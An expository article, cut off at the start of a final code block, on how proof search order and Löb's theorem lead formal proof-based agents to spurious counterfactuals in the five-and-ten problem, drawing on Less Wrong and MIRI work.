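# How search order changes what proof-searching and planning agents choose

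## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

Search order is the sequence in which a decision-making program examines its options, or the proofs, outcomes, moves or plans it uses to compare them. In most programs the order affects only how long the search takes, but in some it also affects what the program chooses. The clearest examples come from decision theory, the study of what makes one choice better than another. In one example, a program whose only aim is money can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It searches for proofs of what each choice would bring, then takes the bill with the better result. It should take the 10, but some programs of this kind take the 5 because of which proof they find first, even though the code has no bugs and every step of the reasoning is valid.

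Proof-based agents are programs that pick an action by searching for formal proofs about what follows from each action. Most of the work on them is in posts on the forum Less Wrong from 2010 onwards and in papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

### A program inside its own world

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev set out the basic model in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). It has two programs. The universe program, U, stands for the whole situation. It takes no input, runs the agent somewhere along the way, and returns a number, the utility, which measures how well things went for the agent. The agent program, A, returns an action. Neither program involves chance, and A has the source code of both. (A program that contains its own source code may sound circular, but a theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that such programs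 exist, as Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, note.)

For the two bills, U returns 10 if A() is 10 and 5 if A() is 5. The agent goes through proofs up to some maximum length and looks for consequence statements, which are sentences of the form "A()=a implies U()=u". One example is "A()=10 implies U()=10", which is easy to prove from the code of U alone. When the search ends, A returns the action that goes with the largest u it found.

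This is an odd way to set up a choice between two bills. The usual way is to compute f(a) for each action a and pick the action with the highest value. Here f(5)=5 and f(10)=10, so the agent takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game, presses buttons and watches the screen. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that plugging in each possible action would give the right values if the utility depends only on the action. This method runs into trouble when something else in the world also computes the agent's decision.

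Newcomb's problem is the standard case. One box holds 1,000 dollars. A second box holds 1,000,000 dollars if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects it to take both. Slepnev writes the prediction as another call to A inside U. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov changed the code so that the prediction comes from a different-looking program that always returns the same output as A, and U becomes a function that takes the action as its input. Changing that input doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes always comes out 1,000 dollars ahead. An agent that reasons this way collects 1,000 dollars, when it could have collected 1,000,000 by taking only the second box. The function shows how the agent's decision affects the payoff through the input, but hides the equally important effect through the prediction.

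Copies of the agent cause the same problem. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe two identical programs playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent treats its copy's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating then brings 2p on average and defecting brings 2p+1, so defecting looks better whatever p is. But the copies cannot choose differently, so the agent should compare the 2 it gets if both cooperate with the 1 it gets if both defect.

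Slepnev's model therefore leaves A to work out where its decision makes a difference from the code of U, which doesn't label the copies of A. If some proof shows that another program returns whatever A returns, the search can find it. This adds little in worlds where every call to A is explicit. When a reader of Slepnev's post asked what the method adds over replacing each call with a constant and running the result, the answer was "Admittedly, not much." The two bills make up such a world, so a failure there counts against a method designed for harder cases.

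The model is based on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein trace UDT to two ideas. The first is that an agent should choose a policy, meaning a complete rule from observations to actions, and not reconsider it after making an observation. The second is that the agent should judge a policy by supposing that its algorithm outputs that policy everywhere the algorithm runs, including in predictors and copies. Dai left open how an agent would work out the consequences, a part Nesov describes as an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Proof search is one way to work them out. In the simple models, a policy is just an action because the agents observe nothing before they act.

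### Proof, truth and vacuous truth

The proofs are written in a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover counting, adding and multiplying the natural numbers and include the principle of induction. PA is only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers. Programs can be coded the same way, so PA can prove statements about A and U.

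A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, such as "A()=5" and "A()≠5". It is sound if it proves only true sentences. If a system proved "A()≠10" and the agent then took the 10, the system would be unsound, but it could still be consistent, because it might not prove "A()=10". The two properties are easy to confuse. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" at a step where only "unsound" was right, and corrected it after a reader objected. The literature on these agents assumes that PA is sound.

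Logicians write □P for "P is provable", which here means provable in PA. So □(2+2=4) is true, and □(2+2=5) is false if PA is consistent. Since □P is itself a sentence of arithmetic, PA can also prove things about what PA proves.

A provability oracle is an idealised device that immediately returns yes or no for whether a sentence has a proof. It would return yes for "2+2=4" and no for "2+2=5". No ordinary program can do this for every sentence. A program can list the theorems of PA one by one, but it has no general way to tell whether a sentence that has not yet appeared ever will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* treats this difference between listing and deciding as central to Gödel's first theorem. Slepnev used the oracle to remove the maximum proof length, "a magic constant in the code" that has nothing to do with U. Soares and Fallenstein consider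 the idealisation acceptable because they want a definition of the best choice rather than an algorithm anyone would run.

The word "implies" in a consequence statement has its meaning from formal logic, where "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, the statement is vacuously true, whatever Q is. For example, "if 7 is even, then 7 equals a million" is true. Suppose A takes the 10. Then "A()=5 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=5 implies U()=0" are both true, because A()=5 is false. An agent takes only one action, so every consequence statement about any other action is vacuously true.

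An agent can choose the worse action even when it relies only on true statements. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post described a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent in this example assigns 99% probability to the sentences "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5", so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are true, but the first is true only because the agent never took action 1.

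Requiring a statement to be provable protects the agent better than requiring it only to be true. Suppose PA proves the sensible statement "A()=1 implies U()=1,000". It can prove a rival statement with a different utility only if it can also prove "A()≠1", because the two statements together rule out action 1. Slepnev argued that an agent that takes the largest utility it finds will not find a proof of "A()≠1". From "A()≠1", PA could prove that action 1 brings any sum, however large. The agent would then take action 1, and PA would have proved something false. This argument works only if the agent finds proofs of the enormous sums before it acts. An agent that stops at the first utility it can prove for each action may never find them.

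### Löb's theorem

How could PA come to prove anything about what A will choose, when A is itself waiting on PA's proofs? The answer runs through a theorem from 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* tells its history: in 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, and three years later Martin Löb showed that PA proves every such sentence. His general result is this:

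If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for the sentences P that it also proves. This is surprising because PA is sound, so □P → P is true for every sentence P. When P is "0=1", □P → P amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0=1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this claim, it would also prove 0=1. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

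The proof needs three facts about the box. If PA proves P, it also proves □P. PA proves that whenever an implication and its if-part are both provable, so is its then-part. And PA proves □P → □□P: if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. The proof also needs Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, which supplies a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "□L → P", roughly "if this sentence is provable, then P". The steps, which follow the version that the logician Graham Priest gives in an essay in *Inference* (2021), are these:

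1. Assume that PA proves □P → P, and build L for this P.
2. Reason inside PA, and suppose that L is provable. Then "□L → P" is provable as well, because L is equivalent to it.
3. By the third fact, □L is provable too.
4. From "□L → P" and □L together, P is provable. So PA has now proved □L → □P.
5. By the assumption in step 1, □P gives P. So PA proves □L → P.
6. But "□L → P" is equivalent to L. So PA proves L.
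7. Since PA proves L, it proves □L. With step 5, it proves P.

This argument can seem like a trick. Priest points out that replacing "provable" with "true" in the same steps gives Curry's paradox, which yields any conclusion at all. On the standard account, the argument about provability is a valid proof, but the argument about truth fails because the principle it starts from does not hold for every sentence.

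Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015) explains that the theorem comes up often in this field because it shows in simple form what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. For example, a program A could ask the oracle whether "A()=5" is provable, then take the 5 if the answer is yes and the 10 otherwise. From this code alone, PA can prove □(A()=5) → A()=5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A()=5, so the oracle returns yes and A takes the 5, even though the code never compares 5 with 10. The wrong choice in the five-and-ten problem arises similarly, except that the agent there does compare the two, using consequence statements.

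### When order can matter

An agent's choice is order-dependent if changing only the search order, or the order in which someone presents the options, changes the choice. For an agent that searches through proofs, the search order is the order in which it goes through them. An agent with an oracle never handles a proof, so its search order is the order in which it asks the oracle questions.

If an agent values every option correctly and no two options tie for best, the order in which it considers them doesn't change its choice, just as shuffling a list of numbers doesn't change which is largest. Order can therefore affect a choice in only three ways.

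The agent may stop early. A program that accepts the first bill worth at least 4 dollars takes whichever bill it looks at first.

When several actions are equally good, an agent needs a rule for choosing among them. Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the highest-numbered one, so renumbering the actions can change which one it takes but not how much utility it gets.

An agent's evaluations may also depend on the choice it is about to make. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for any proof about which actions lead to which utilities and acts on what it finds, so its action depends on the order of the proof search. Slepnev pointed out the danger in 2011: a search with no length limit may first find a "silly" statement about an action and stop there, and the resulting decision can make the statement true by making its if-part false. Adding one line to the tiny program above shows the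 effect of order alone. Suppose the program first checks whether "A()=5" is provable and takes the 5 if so, then checks whether "A()=10" is provable and takes the 10 if so, and takes the 10 if neither is provable. By the same argument as before, it takes the 5. If we swap only the order of the checks, Löb's theorem applies to "A()=10" instead, and the program takes the 10.

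## The five-and-ten problem

An agent that compares two actions by their proved consequences can go wrong much like the small program that checks whether "A()=5" is provable. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out this danger. The agent finds a valid proof that the better action has a bad result, but the proof is valid only because the agent then avoids that action. Such a proof is called a spurious proof, and the sentence it proves is a spurious counterfactual. This is a statement about an action's consequences that is true only because the agent doesn't take the action, so it gives no information about what the action would lead to. The five-and-ten problem is named after the usual example, the choice between the $5 and $10 bills.

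Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the actions one at a time. For each action it tries possible utilities in a fixed order, asks the provability oracle about each consequence statement, and keeps the first utility that gets a yes. Here is an agent of that kind for the two bills, with an order that produces the failure:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5:  return 5
    if A() == 10: return 10

def A():
    for the 5, try u = 5, 0, 10 in turn:
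        keep the first u where PA proves "A()=5 implies U()=u"
    for the 10, try u = 0, 5, 10 in turn:
        keep the first u where PA proves "A()=10 implies U()=u"
    return the action with the larger u
```

For the 10-dollar bill, the oracle answers yes for 0. One would expect it to answer no for 0, no for 5 and yes for 10, because the bill is worth 10. The agent keeps 0 for the 10-dollar bill and 5 for the 5-dollar bill, so it takes the 5.

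### The derivation

Benson-Tilsen's derivation has nine lines, and PA proves each of them. The arrow means "implies". A star marks a line that goes from "a proof exists" to "A finds it".

1. A()=5 → U()=5. This follows from the code of U.
2. □(A()=5 → U()=5). PA has proved line 1, so it also proves that line 1 is provable.
3. (∗) A finds the proof of "A()=5 → U()=5".
4. □(A()=5) → □(A()=5). Any sentence implies itself.
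5. □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10). A returns only one action, so a proof that it takes the 5 gives a proof that it doesn't take the 10.
6. □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 → U()=0). If "A()=10" is provably false, then anything provably follows from it.
7. (∗) □(A()=5) → A finds the proof of "A()=10 → U()=0".
8. □(A()=5) → A()=5. A now has 5 for one bill and 0 for the other, so it takes the 5.
9. A()=5. This follows from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

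Line 4 is logically trivial, but it introduces the assumption that A provably takes the 5, which lines 5 to 8 carry along. By line 8, the derivation shows only that A takes the 5 *if* PA proves that it does, and there is no reason yet to think PA proves this. Line 8 has the form □P → P, where P is "A()=5", so by Löb's theorem PA proves P itself.

Once PA proves "A()=5", the if-parts of lines 5 to 7 are also true. There is a proof that A doesn't take the 10, and so there is a proof that taking the 10 yields 0. The oracle therefore answers yes to the agent's first question about the 10-dollar bill. Any utility below 5 would work in place of 0; *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) uses 1.

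### A proof can exist without the agent finding it

The argument depends on the starred lines. The 10-dollar bill always has a competing proof, because the code of U gives a short proof of "A()=10 implies U()=10" whatever A does. If A reached that sentence first, it would keep the 10 and never check 0.

Line 3 causes little trouble. There is an actual proof in PA of "A()=5 implies U()=5", and in the code, A checks this sentence before any other sentence about the 5-dollar bill.

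Line 7 is harder because the derivation in PA assumes that a proof exists without specifying one. To conclude that A will find it, PA has to prove something about the search order. Benson-Tilsen's condition is that if a proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0" exists, it comes before any proof that gives the 10-dollar bill a different utility. This is obvious in the code above, since A checks 0 first and the oracle finds a proof of any length. The condition is demanding for an agent without an oracle, which has to generate proofs one after another, because PA would have to prove facts about the order of those proofs.

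If PA could always infer from a proof's existence that A finds it, the argument would also work with the bills swapped. Suppose PA proves that A takes the 10. Then PA also proves that A doesn't take the 5, and therefore that "A()=5 implies U()=0". A finds a proof of this implication and the ordinary proof that taking the 10 yields 10, so it takes the 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A()=10". But PA already proves "A()=5", so it would be inconsistent.

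So at least one of the two arguments must fail for any particular agent. The argument that A takes the 5 works only if A reaches 0 before 10 in the list of utilities for the 10-dollar bill, and the argument that it takes the 10 works only if A reaches 10 before 0. With the list in the code above, the swapped argument fails because PA would have to prove that the oracle returns "no" for 0, and PA can't prove that anything is unprovable without proving its own consistency.

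Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous, because an agent that knows in what order it would find proofs, if they existed, may reason badly about some of its actions. This result is uncomfortable because we would normally expect an agent to do better the more it knows about itself.

### Every sentence the agent relies on is true

It is tempting to look for the line where something false gets in. There isn't one. Four consequence statements matter here, and their truth depends on what A does as follows:

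| Sentence | If A takes the 5 | If A takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A()=5 implies U()=5 | true | true |
| A()=10 implies U()=10 | true | true |
| A()=10 implies U()=0 | true | false |
| A()=5 implies U()=0 | false | true |

The agent above takes the 5, so the sentence that gives the 10-dollar bill a value of 0 is true. It is also provable, and so is the sentence that gives the bill its actual value of 10. The two sentences don't contradict each other, and together they imply that the agent doesn't take the 10, which is correct.

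The genuine counterfactuals are true in both columns of the table, which makes them a good guide to action. A spurious counterfactual is true only in the column where the agent doesn't take the bill it describes. An outside observer can see this difference in the table, but the agent checks only whether a sentence is provable, and both kinds are.

The problem is therefore how the agent uses its proofs. It needs to know what it *would* get if it took the 10-dollar bill, but it treats "implies" as if it meant "would". LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* describes the resulting evaluations as self-fulfilling: an agent that knows it will go left can prove that going right yields −10, and that low value then gives it a reason to go left.

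Demski and Garrabrant point out that more thought or more learning doesn't remove the mistake. The agent expects 5 dollars from the 5-dollar bill and receives 5 dollars. It never takes the 10-dollar bill, so it never sees its prediction about that bill fail.

### The version in *Embedded Agency*

Most people who meet the problem today probably meet it in Demski and Garrabrant's form, where the agent is simpler. The universe program is the same. The agent spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of this form:

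"[A()=5 implies U()=x] and [A()=10 implies U()=y]", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.

If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

That makes nine possible sentences. Only three have x greater than y: the pairs (5, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 5). The last two pairs assign a payoff of 10 dollars to taking the 5-dollar bill. If PA proved either of those sentences, the agent would take the 5 and get 5, so PA would have proved something false. That leaves one sentence, P, that can make a sound search choose the wrong bill: "if A takes the 5 it gets 5, and if A takes the 10 it gets 0".

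Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and returns 5. The first half of P is then true because the universe returns 5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves P by Löb's theorem, and the agent takes the 5.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a post on Less Wrong, simplifies the agent's rule to "if I can prove that I will take the 5, I take the 5". This simplification is exact for the two bills, because PA can prove that P holds if and only if A takes the 5. P and the fact that the 10-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars together imply that A doesn't take the 10, so A takes the 5. Conversely, if A takes the 5, P follows. The comparison between x and y therefore doesn't affect the choice, and the agent is the small program from the discussion of Löb's theorem with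 some arithmetic added.

This derivation barely depends on the search order, unlike Benson-Tilsen's. The agent keeps searching after it finds the sentence with the correct values, x=5 and y=10, because that sentence gives it no reason to return 5. All three sentences that can end the search lead to the same action, so it doesn't matter which one the agent finds first.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the program asymmetric: the agent needs a proof to take the 5 but takes the 10 by default. In a comment on their *Decision Theory* (2018), a post with the same example, a reader called Jozdien asked why the argument should favour the 5 when a matching sentence favours the 10. Demski agreed that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code, and that the reverse design would take the 10. In an agent that acts on the first proof in favour of either bill,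 the asymmetry is harder to spot because it lies in the order of the proof search. Demski added that people who build theorem provers don't usually think about how that order might affect which theorems are true.

### Doubts about the argument

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another Less Wrong post, makes the most careful objection. It examines the step "if P is provable, the agent takes the 5" and claims that the argument fails on either of two readings of the agent. If the agent stops at any proof that one bill is better, it might find a proof in favour of the 10 first, and it can't rule this out just because P is provable. If the agent ignores everything except P, the step holds, but the agent has then been built to search for a proof of one arbitrary sentence and either take the 5 or run forever, so it is unsurprising that it never takes the 10.

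The point about stopping early is correct, and Benson-Tilsen marks the same gap with stars. For an agent that stops at any proof, the derivation works only with the right knowledge of the search order. The five-and-ten problem is therefore not inevitable for every agent with access to its own code.

The complaint about the arbitrary sentence doesn't quite fit the agent in *Embedded Agency*, which looks at nine sentences and returns 10 when its time runs out. A programmer could easily think it sensible to take the 5 if it is provably better and otherwise take the 10, as this agent does. Still, the objection has some force, since only proofs in favour of the 5 can change what the agent does. A commenter replied to the post that the problem isn't tied to one algorithm, and that its core is what an agent could be thinking in a world where it takes the 5. That may be so, but it doesn't show whether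 a given agent takes the 5, which has to be worked out from the agent's code.

Several readers ask why the agent doesn't simply find the honest proof. The honest sentence is provable from the code of U in every version, so one commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* was wrong to suspect that the agent had forgotten what the other bill was worth and was free to assume it was worth 0. The agent in *Embedded Agency* may well find the honest proof almost immediately, but its rule doesn't use it. The proof would help Benson-Tilsen's agent, but that agent settles on 0 before it would have searched for it. Another commenter on the same post suggested letting the agent act on a proof in favour of either bill, and someone replied that the agent might not find the honest proof first.

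Some people are also suspicious of Löb's theorem itself. One commenter had understood it to say that you can't prove something is unprovable, and didn't see how it could lead an agent to a false belief. Another answered that the agent doesn't acquire a false belief, and that the two versions of the theorem are closely related. "If P is provable, then P is true" is equivalent to "if P is false, then P is not provable". A designer who wants to trust the rule "take the 5 if it is provably better" would like PA to prove that if the 5 is worse, there is no proof that it is better. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves that the 5 is better.

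Eigil Rischel raised a sharper version of this worry in a comment on *Decision Theory*, using the mirror image of P, "if A takes the 5 it gets 0, and if A takes the 10 it gets 10". Rischel asked whether a proof of this sentence would make it true in the same way. If so, PA would prove it too, by Löb's theorem, the agent would take both bills, and the system would be inconsistent. Rischel found the answer after a reply from another reader, Gurkenglas. The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof in favour of the 5, and takes the 10 only if it *fails* to find one. A proof of the mirror sentence guarantees that failure only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. So PA doesn't prove "if the mirror sentence is provable, it is true", and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

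LessWrong's *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the problem, in which the agent reasons that it is a money-optimizer, so if it chose the 5, the 5 would have to be more money than the 10, and therefore it should choose the 5. A commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objected that "I am a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, which an agent could give up after watching itself take the smaller bill. This seems a fair objection to the informal version, but the formal derivation doesn't assume that the agent is a money-optimizer. It uses only the code of A and U.

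Finally, some readers accept the derivation but deny that anything has gone wrong. Ian Televan argued that the agent in *Embedded Agency* was never written to find the maximum, so it hasn't failed if it doesn't find it. Demski answered that the agent is supposed to do well, whatever function it computes, and that 5 is worse than 10. He added that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs could write such an agent by accident, and that someone had once seriously proposed a similar one.

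Konstantin Surkov asked what is so hard to formalise, given that people easily take the 10. Demski replied that a person who knows they will take the 10 may also have absurd ideas about taking the 5, for example that they would have to be blind to do it. Those ideas do no harm because the person still takes the 10. The formal agent can take the 5 while having equally absurd ideas about taking the 10, and those ideas then keep it from changing its mind.

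### Which agents the argument covers

Fallenstein's note classifies agent designs by whether they require information about actions the agent doesn't take. A utility maximiser requires this information because it compares the action it takes with the alternatives. It can therefore rely on an if-then statement whose if-part is false.

An agent that only checks the action it takes is safe from vacuous proofs. Fallenstein's example is the tiling agent of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a model of agents that modify themselves. It takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal. When it takes the action, the if-part of the if-then sentence it proved is true, so the sentence can't be vacuous. A satisficer, which accepts any action that provably brings at least some fixed amount, works the same way. If the amount is 7, the agent can't take the 5, because PA would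 have had to prove that the 5 brings at least 7. But the satisficer is safe because it doesn't compare actions, so if the amount is 4, it has no reason to prefer the 10 to the 5.

Realistic agents can rarely prove that any action is the best one, but Fallenstein shows that the problem also arises for a more modest design, the "meliorizer". This agent has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove, within a time limit, that some other action is better. With the 10 as the fallback, it can prove that if it takes the 10 it gets 1, and then take the 5, which makes that conditional true. The agent in *Embedded Agency* is a meliorizer, though the paper doesn't call it one. With the 5 as the fallback instead, a proof that the 10 is better would lead the agent to take the 10. The design is at risk exactly when its fallback is the better action, and a designer who doesn't know in advance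 which decision the agent will face can't ensure that the fallback is the worse one.

Whether a spurious proof changes a maximiser's choice depends on the details of its search. If Slepnev's original agent finds proofs both that the 10-dollar bill yields 0 and that it yields 10, it uses the larger number, so the spurious proof has no effect.

LessWrong's entry describes a fault in which the agent concludes that it will never choose the 5, and then takes the 5 for the enormous utility that follows vacuously. Slepnev's argument about enormous sums rules this out for the original agent if PA is sound. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* identified the step where the faulty reasoning fails. After finding the two honest proofs, the agent could conclude that no others exist only if it knew that its reasoning was consistent, and it can't prove this. So the original agent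 takes the 10, provided that the honest proof about the 10-dollar bill fits within its length limit.

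## Which proof the agent finds first

An agent without a provability oracle has to generate and check proofs one by one, and eventually stop. Its choice can then depend on how many proofs it checks and which ones come first.

### Reading up to a fixed length

Slepnev's agent of 2010 goes through every proof up to a maximum length before it acts. If the limit is high enough, it takes the 10-dollar bill. It finds a proof of the true sentence "A()=10 implies U()=10", so the largest utility it finds is at least 10. The agent then takes the action in the sentence with the largest utility, which makes the if-part of that sentence true. Since PA is sound, the agent receives that utility. Only the 10-dollar bill gives a utility of at least 10, so the agent must have taken it.

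The order of the proofs doesn't matter to this argument, because the agent reads every proof within the limit before it compares utilities. In a comment on his own *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev wrote that the honest proofs "kill" the spurious ones.

The agent takes the 10-dollar bill, so the sentence that gives that bill a value of 0 is false and has no proof in a sound system. PA does prove that taking the 5-dollar bill yields enormous sums, but every such proof is beyond the limit, because the agent would take the 5 if it found one.

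How high the limit must be depends on U. If the honest proof about the 10-dollar bill is too long to fit, the agent may have only the honest proof about the 5-dollar bill and take the 5, even without a spurious proof. An early reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* thought that the agent would always optimise, except in worlds so complicated that the proofs get too long.

A generous limit also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. The same reader doubted that the agent could solve even Newcomb's problem this way, and Slepnev agreed that the method was "completely impractical". A practical version would have to stop sooner, for example once it had proved one utility for each action. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* proposed this agent and argued that spurious proofs couldn't affect it, since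 it returns the best action it has found. Slepnev replied that it might find a correct proof that one action brings 5 and a spurious proof that the other brings 0, then stop and take the 5.

### A correct prover with a bad order

A correct prover isn't a sufficient safeguard, as Vladimir Nesov (2012) showed with Newcomb's problem in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. In this problem, taking one box pays 1,000,000 dollars and taking both pays 1,000. Suppose that the inference system instead starts its list with "taking one box pays 0" and "taking both pays 1,000". The agent reads these two sentences, takes both boxes and gets 1,000 dollars. Both sentences are then true, the first because the agent didn't take just one box, so someone who checked the system for errors would find none.

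Nesov rightly calls such a system "contrived", but it is still a correct prover, because correctness depends only on which sentences it lists, not on their order. He concludes that the system must also be "natural" in some sense, so that the genuine sentences come before the spurious ones, but he doesn't say in what sense.

### The program Q

Later the same month, Slepnev gave an explicit construction in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from another program and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem itself.

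In Slepnev's first attempt, the proof P was simply an input to the agent. This can't work, because P would have to contain a statement about A(P), and no proof is long enough to contain itself. He therefore added a program Q that produces the proof, so that the proof can refer to itself by the short name Q(). With the actions renamed after the two bills, the programs are:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 5 else 10

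def A(P):
    if P is a valid proof of Best(a, u) for some a and u:
        return a
    otherwise decide in some other way

def Q():
    go through all proofs, in order, until one proves X
    return that proof
```

Best(a, u) stands for the sentence "if the agent takes a, the utility is u, and if it doesn't, the utility is at most u". X is Best(5, 5), or "A(Q())=5 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠5 implies U()≤5", which means that the 5 is the best choice. Q and X refer to each other, which the usual methods for self-reference allow.

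X looks false, because an agent that doesn't take the 5 gets 10 dollars, which is more than 5. But the second half of X is an if-then sentence, and it is vacuously true if the agent takes the 5. So X is true if the agent takes the 5 and false if it doesn't. The proof that it takes the 5 goes as follows:

1. Suppose that X is provable. Q looks for nothing else and doesn't give up, so it eventually finds a proof of X and returns it.
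2. A checks this proof. It is valid and has the required form, with a=5 and u=5, so A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is vacuously true.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the three programs, and PA can carry it out.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
6. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and A takes the 5.

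A checks every line of each proof from Q, and every line is correct. A may also have an excellent method for making decisions on its own, but it never uses that method because Q always gives it a valid proof.

In a comment on the post, Nesov attributed the danger to Q accepting only a spurious argument, ignoring genuine ones, and to the agent acting on whatever Q finds. Here the genuine argument is a short proof, from the code of U, that the 10 is best. An ordinary search would accept that proof, but Q skips it. If an agent takes such a program seriously, Nesov wrote, "it can argue you into doing anything at all". This is hardly an exaggeration, because for any action, one can write a version of Q that looks only for a proof that this action is best, and the same six steps still work. The versions don't contradict each other, because each belongs to a different universe program with a different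 agent's choice in it.

Unlike Benson-Tilsen's derivation, this one needs no assumption about the search order, since Q stops only for a proof of X.

A reader called orthonormal asked whether someone could do the same to a more innocent agent, one that lists proofs by length and acts on the first proof that some action is best, by writing U so that a particular spurious proof is guaranteed to come first. Slepnev didn't know. Another reader, gRR, made several attempts. Slepnev objected to an early one because the agent might find a different proof earlier, so a proof of the spurious sentence wouldn't guarantee that the sentence was true. In a later attempt, U itself searches for a proof that action 1 is best, and if it finds one, it gives 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. The sentence is then provable but not spurious, because action 1 really is best in that universe. gRR noticed this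 and withdrew the solution, and the discussion ended without an answer.

### How it can happen by accident

Q is contrived to make this point, but Slepnev's larger worry was that an ordinary design could end up behaving like it. Suppose the branch of U that pays 10 first runs a long, complicated calculation. The genuine proof that the 10 is best then becomes much longer, because it has to establish the result of the calculation. The spurious proof that the 5 is best stays about the same length, because it shows only that the agent takes the 5, and the code in the other branch is irrelevant to that.

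Suppose that, to save time, a designer has a proof searcher start with the actions that probably have shorter proofs. Many programmers would make this seemingly harmless choice. In the padded universe, the searcher starts with the 5. If it then looks only for a proof that the 5 is best, for as long as it takes, it does exactly what Q does, so the six steps apply to it.

Slepnev also considered a variant in which the slow branch pays 0 instead of 10. The 5 is then the best choice, but the spurious proof is still the shorter one, so the agent may take the 5 because of that proof. A designer who tested the agent only on this variant would see it succeed and learn nothing about how it would do when the slow branch pays 10.

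Demski and Garrabrant extend the point to an agent that looks for any proof about which actions lead to which utilities and then takes the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10 in the ordinary problem, since both non-spurious sentences are very easy to prove. They then replace the universe with one that provably behaves the same but is harder to predict. Spurious proofs don't get much longer, so the shortest proof is now a spurious one that bypasses the complicated code.

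They state this without a derivation, and the details aren't obvious. For this agent, PA would have to show that no honest proof comes earlier on the list. PA can check a finite list by going through it, but the record of that check would be far longer than the proofs on the list, so it would come too late to matter. There may be a shorter argument. The claim is plausible, and a counterexample to a related conjecture gives it some support, but it is less secure than the result about Q.

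### Does the shortest proof describe the real consequence?

For the two bills as originally written, comparing proof lengths gives the right answer. "A()=10 implies U()=10" follows from one line of code, whereas "A()=10 implies U()=0" has a longer proof that uses Löb's theorem. This suggests using proof length to test which if-then sentences describe real consequences.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed such a test in 2011, under which "P implies Q" would count as silly if the most economical way to prove it is to prove that P is false or to prove Q on its own. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. For example, a system could require a page of padding in certain proofs and still prove exactly the same sentences. Any guarantee that the agent chooses well would then depend on the details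 of the order in which the system lists its proofs, and "we have no idea how to talk formally about such things".

This objection is strong, but the standard it sets may be too strict. Slepnev himself accepted in *A model of UDT without proof limits* that an agent might solve a problem and then fail when someone swaps U for a logically equivalent program. U takes no input, so "equivalent" means only that the two programs return the same number. If the agent takes the 10, the universe with two bills is equivalent to a program that just returns 10 and contains no agent. A theory of choice has to treat these two programs differently, so it has to take into account how the code is written. Using proof length is one way to do this, though perhaps not the right one.

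Nesov raised a different difficulty in the comments there. If the best proof about an action is only ten symbols shorter than its rival, the difference hardly shows that it is more natural. A convincing test would need a large gap in length.

Scott Garrabrant's informal conjecture, which came out of a MIRI workshop, requires such a gap. Under the conjecture, if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not ψ", then ψ is a real counterfactual consequence of φ. He deliberately left "much shorter" and "real" undefined. Participants nicknamed it the "trolljecture" because it looked obviously wrong but they struggled to find a counterexample.

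*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* supplied one. In slightly compressed form, its programs are:

```
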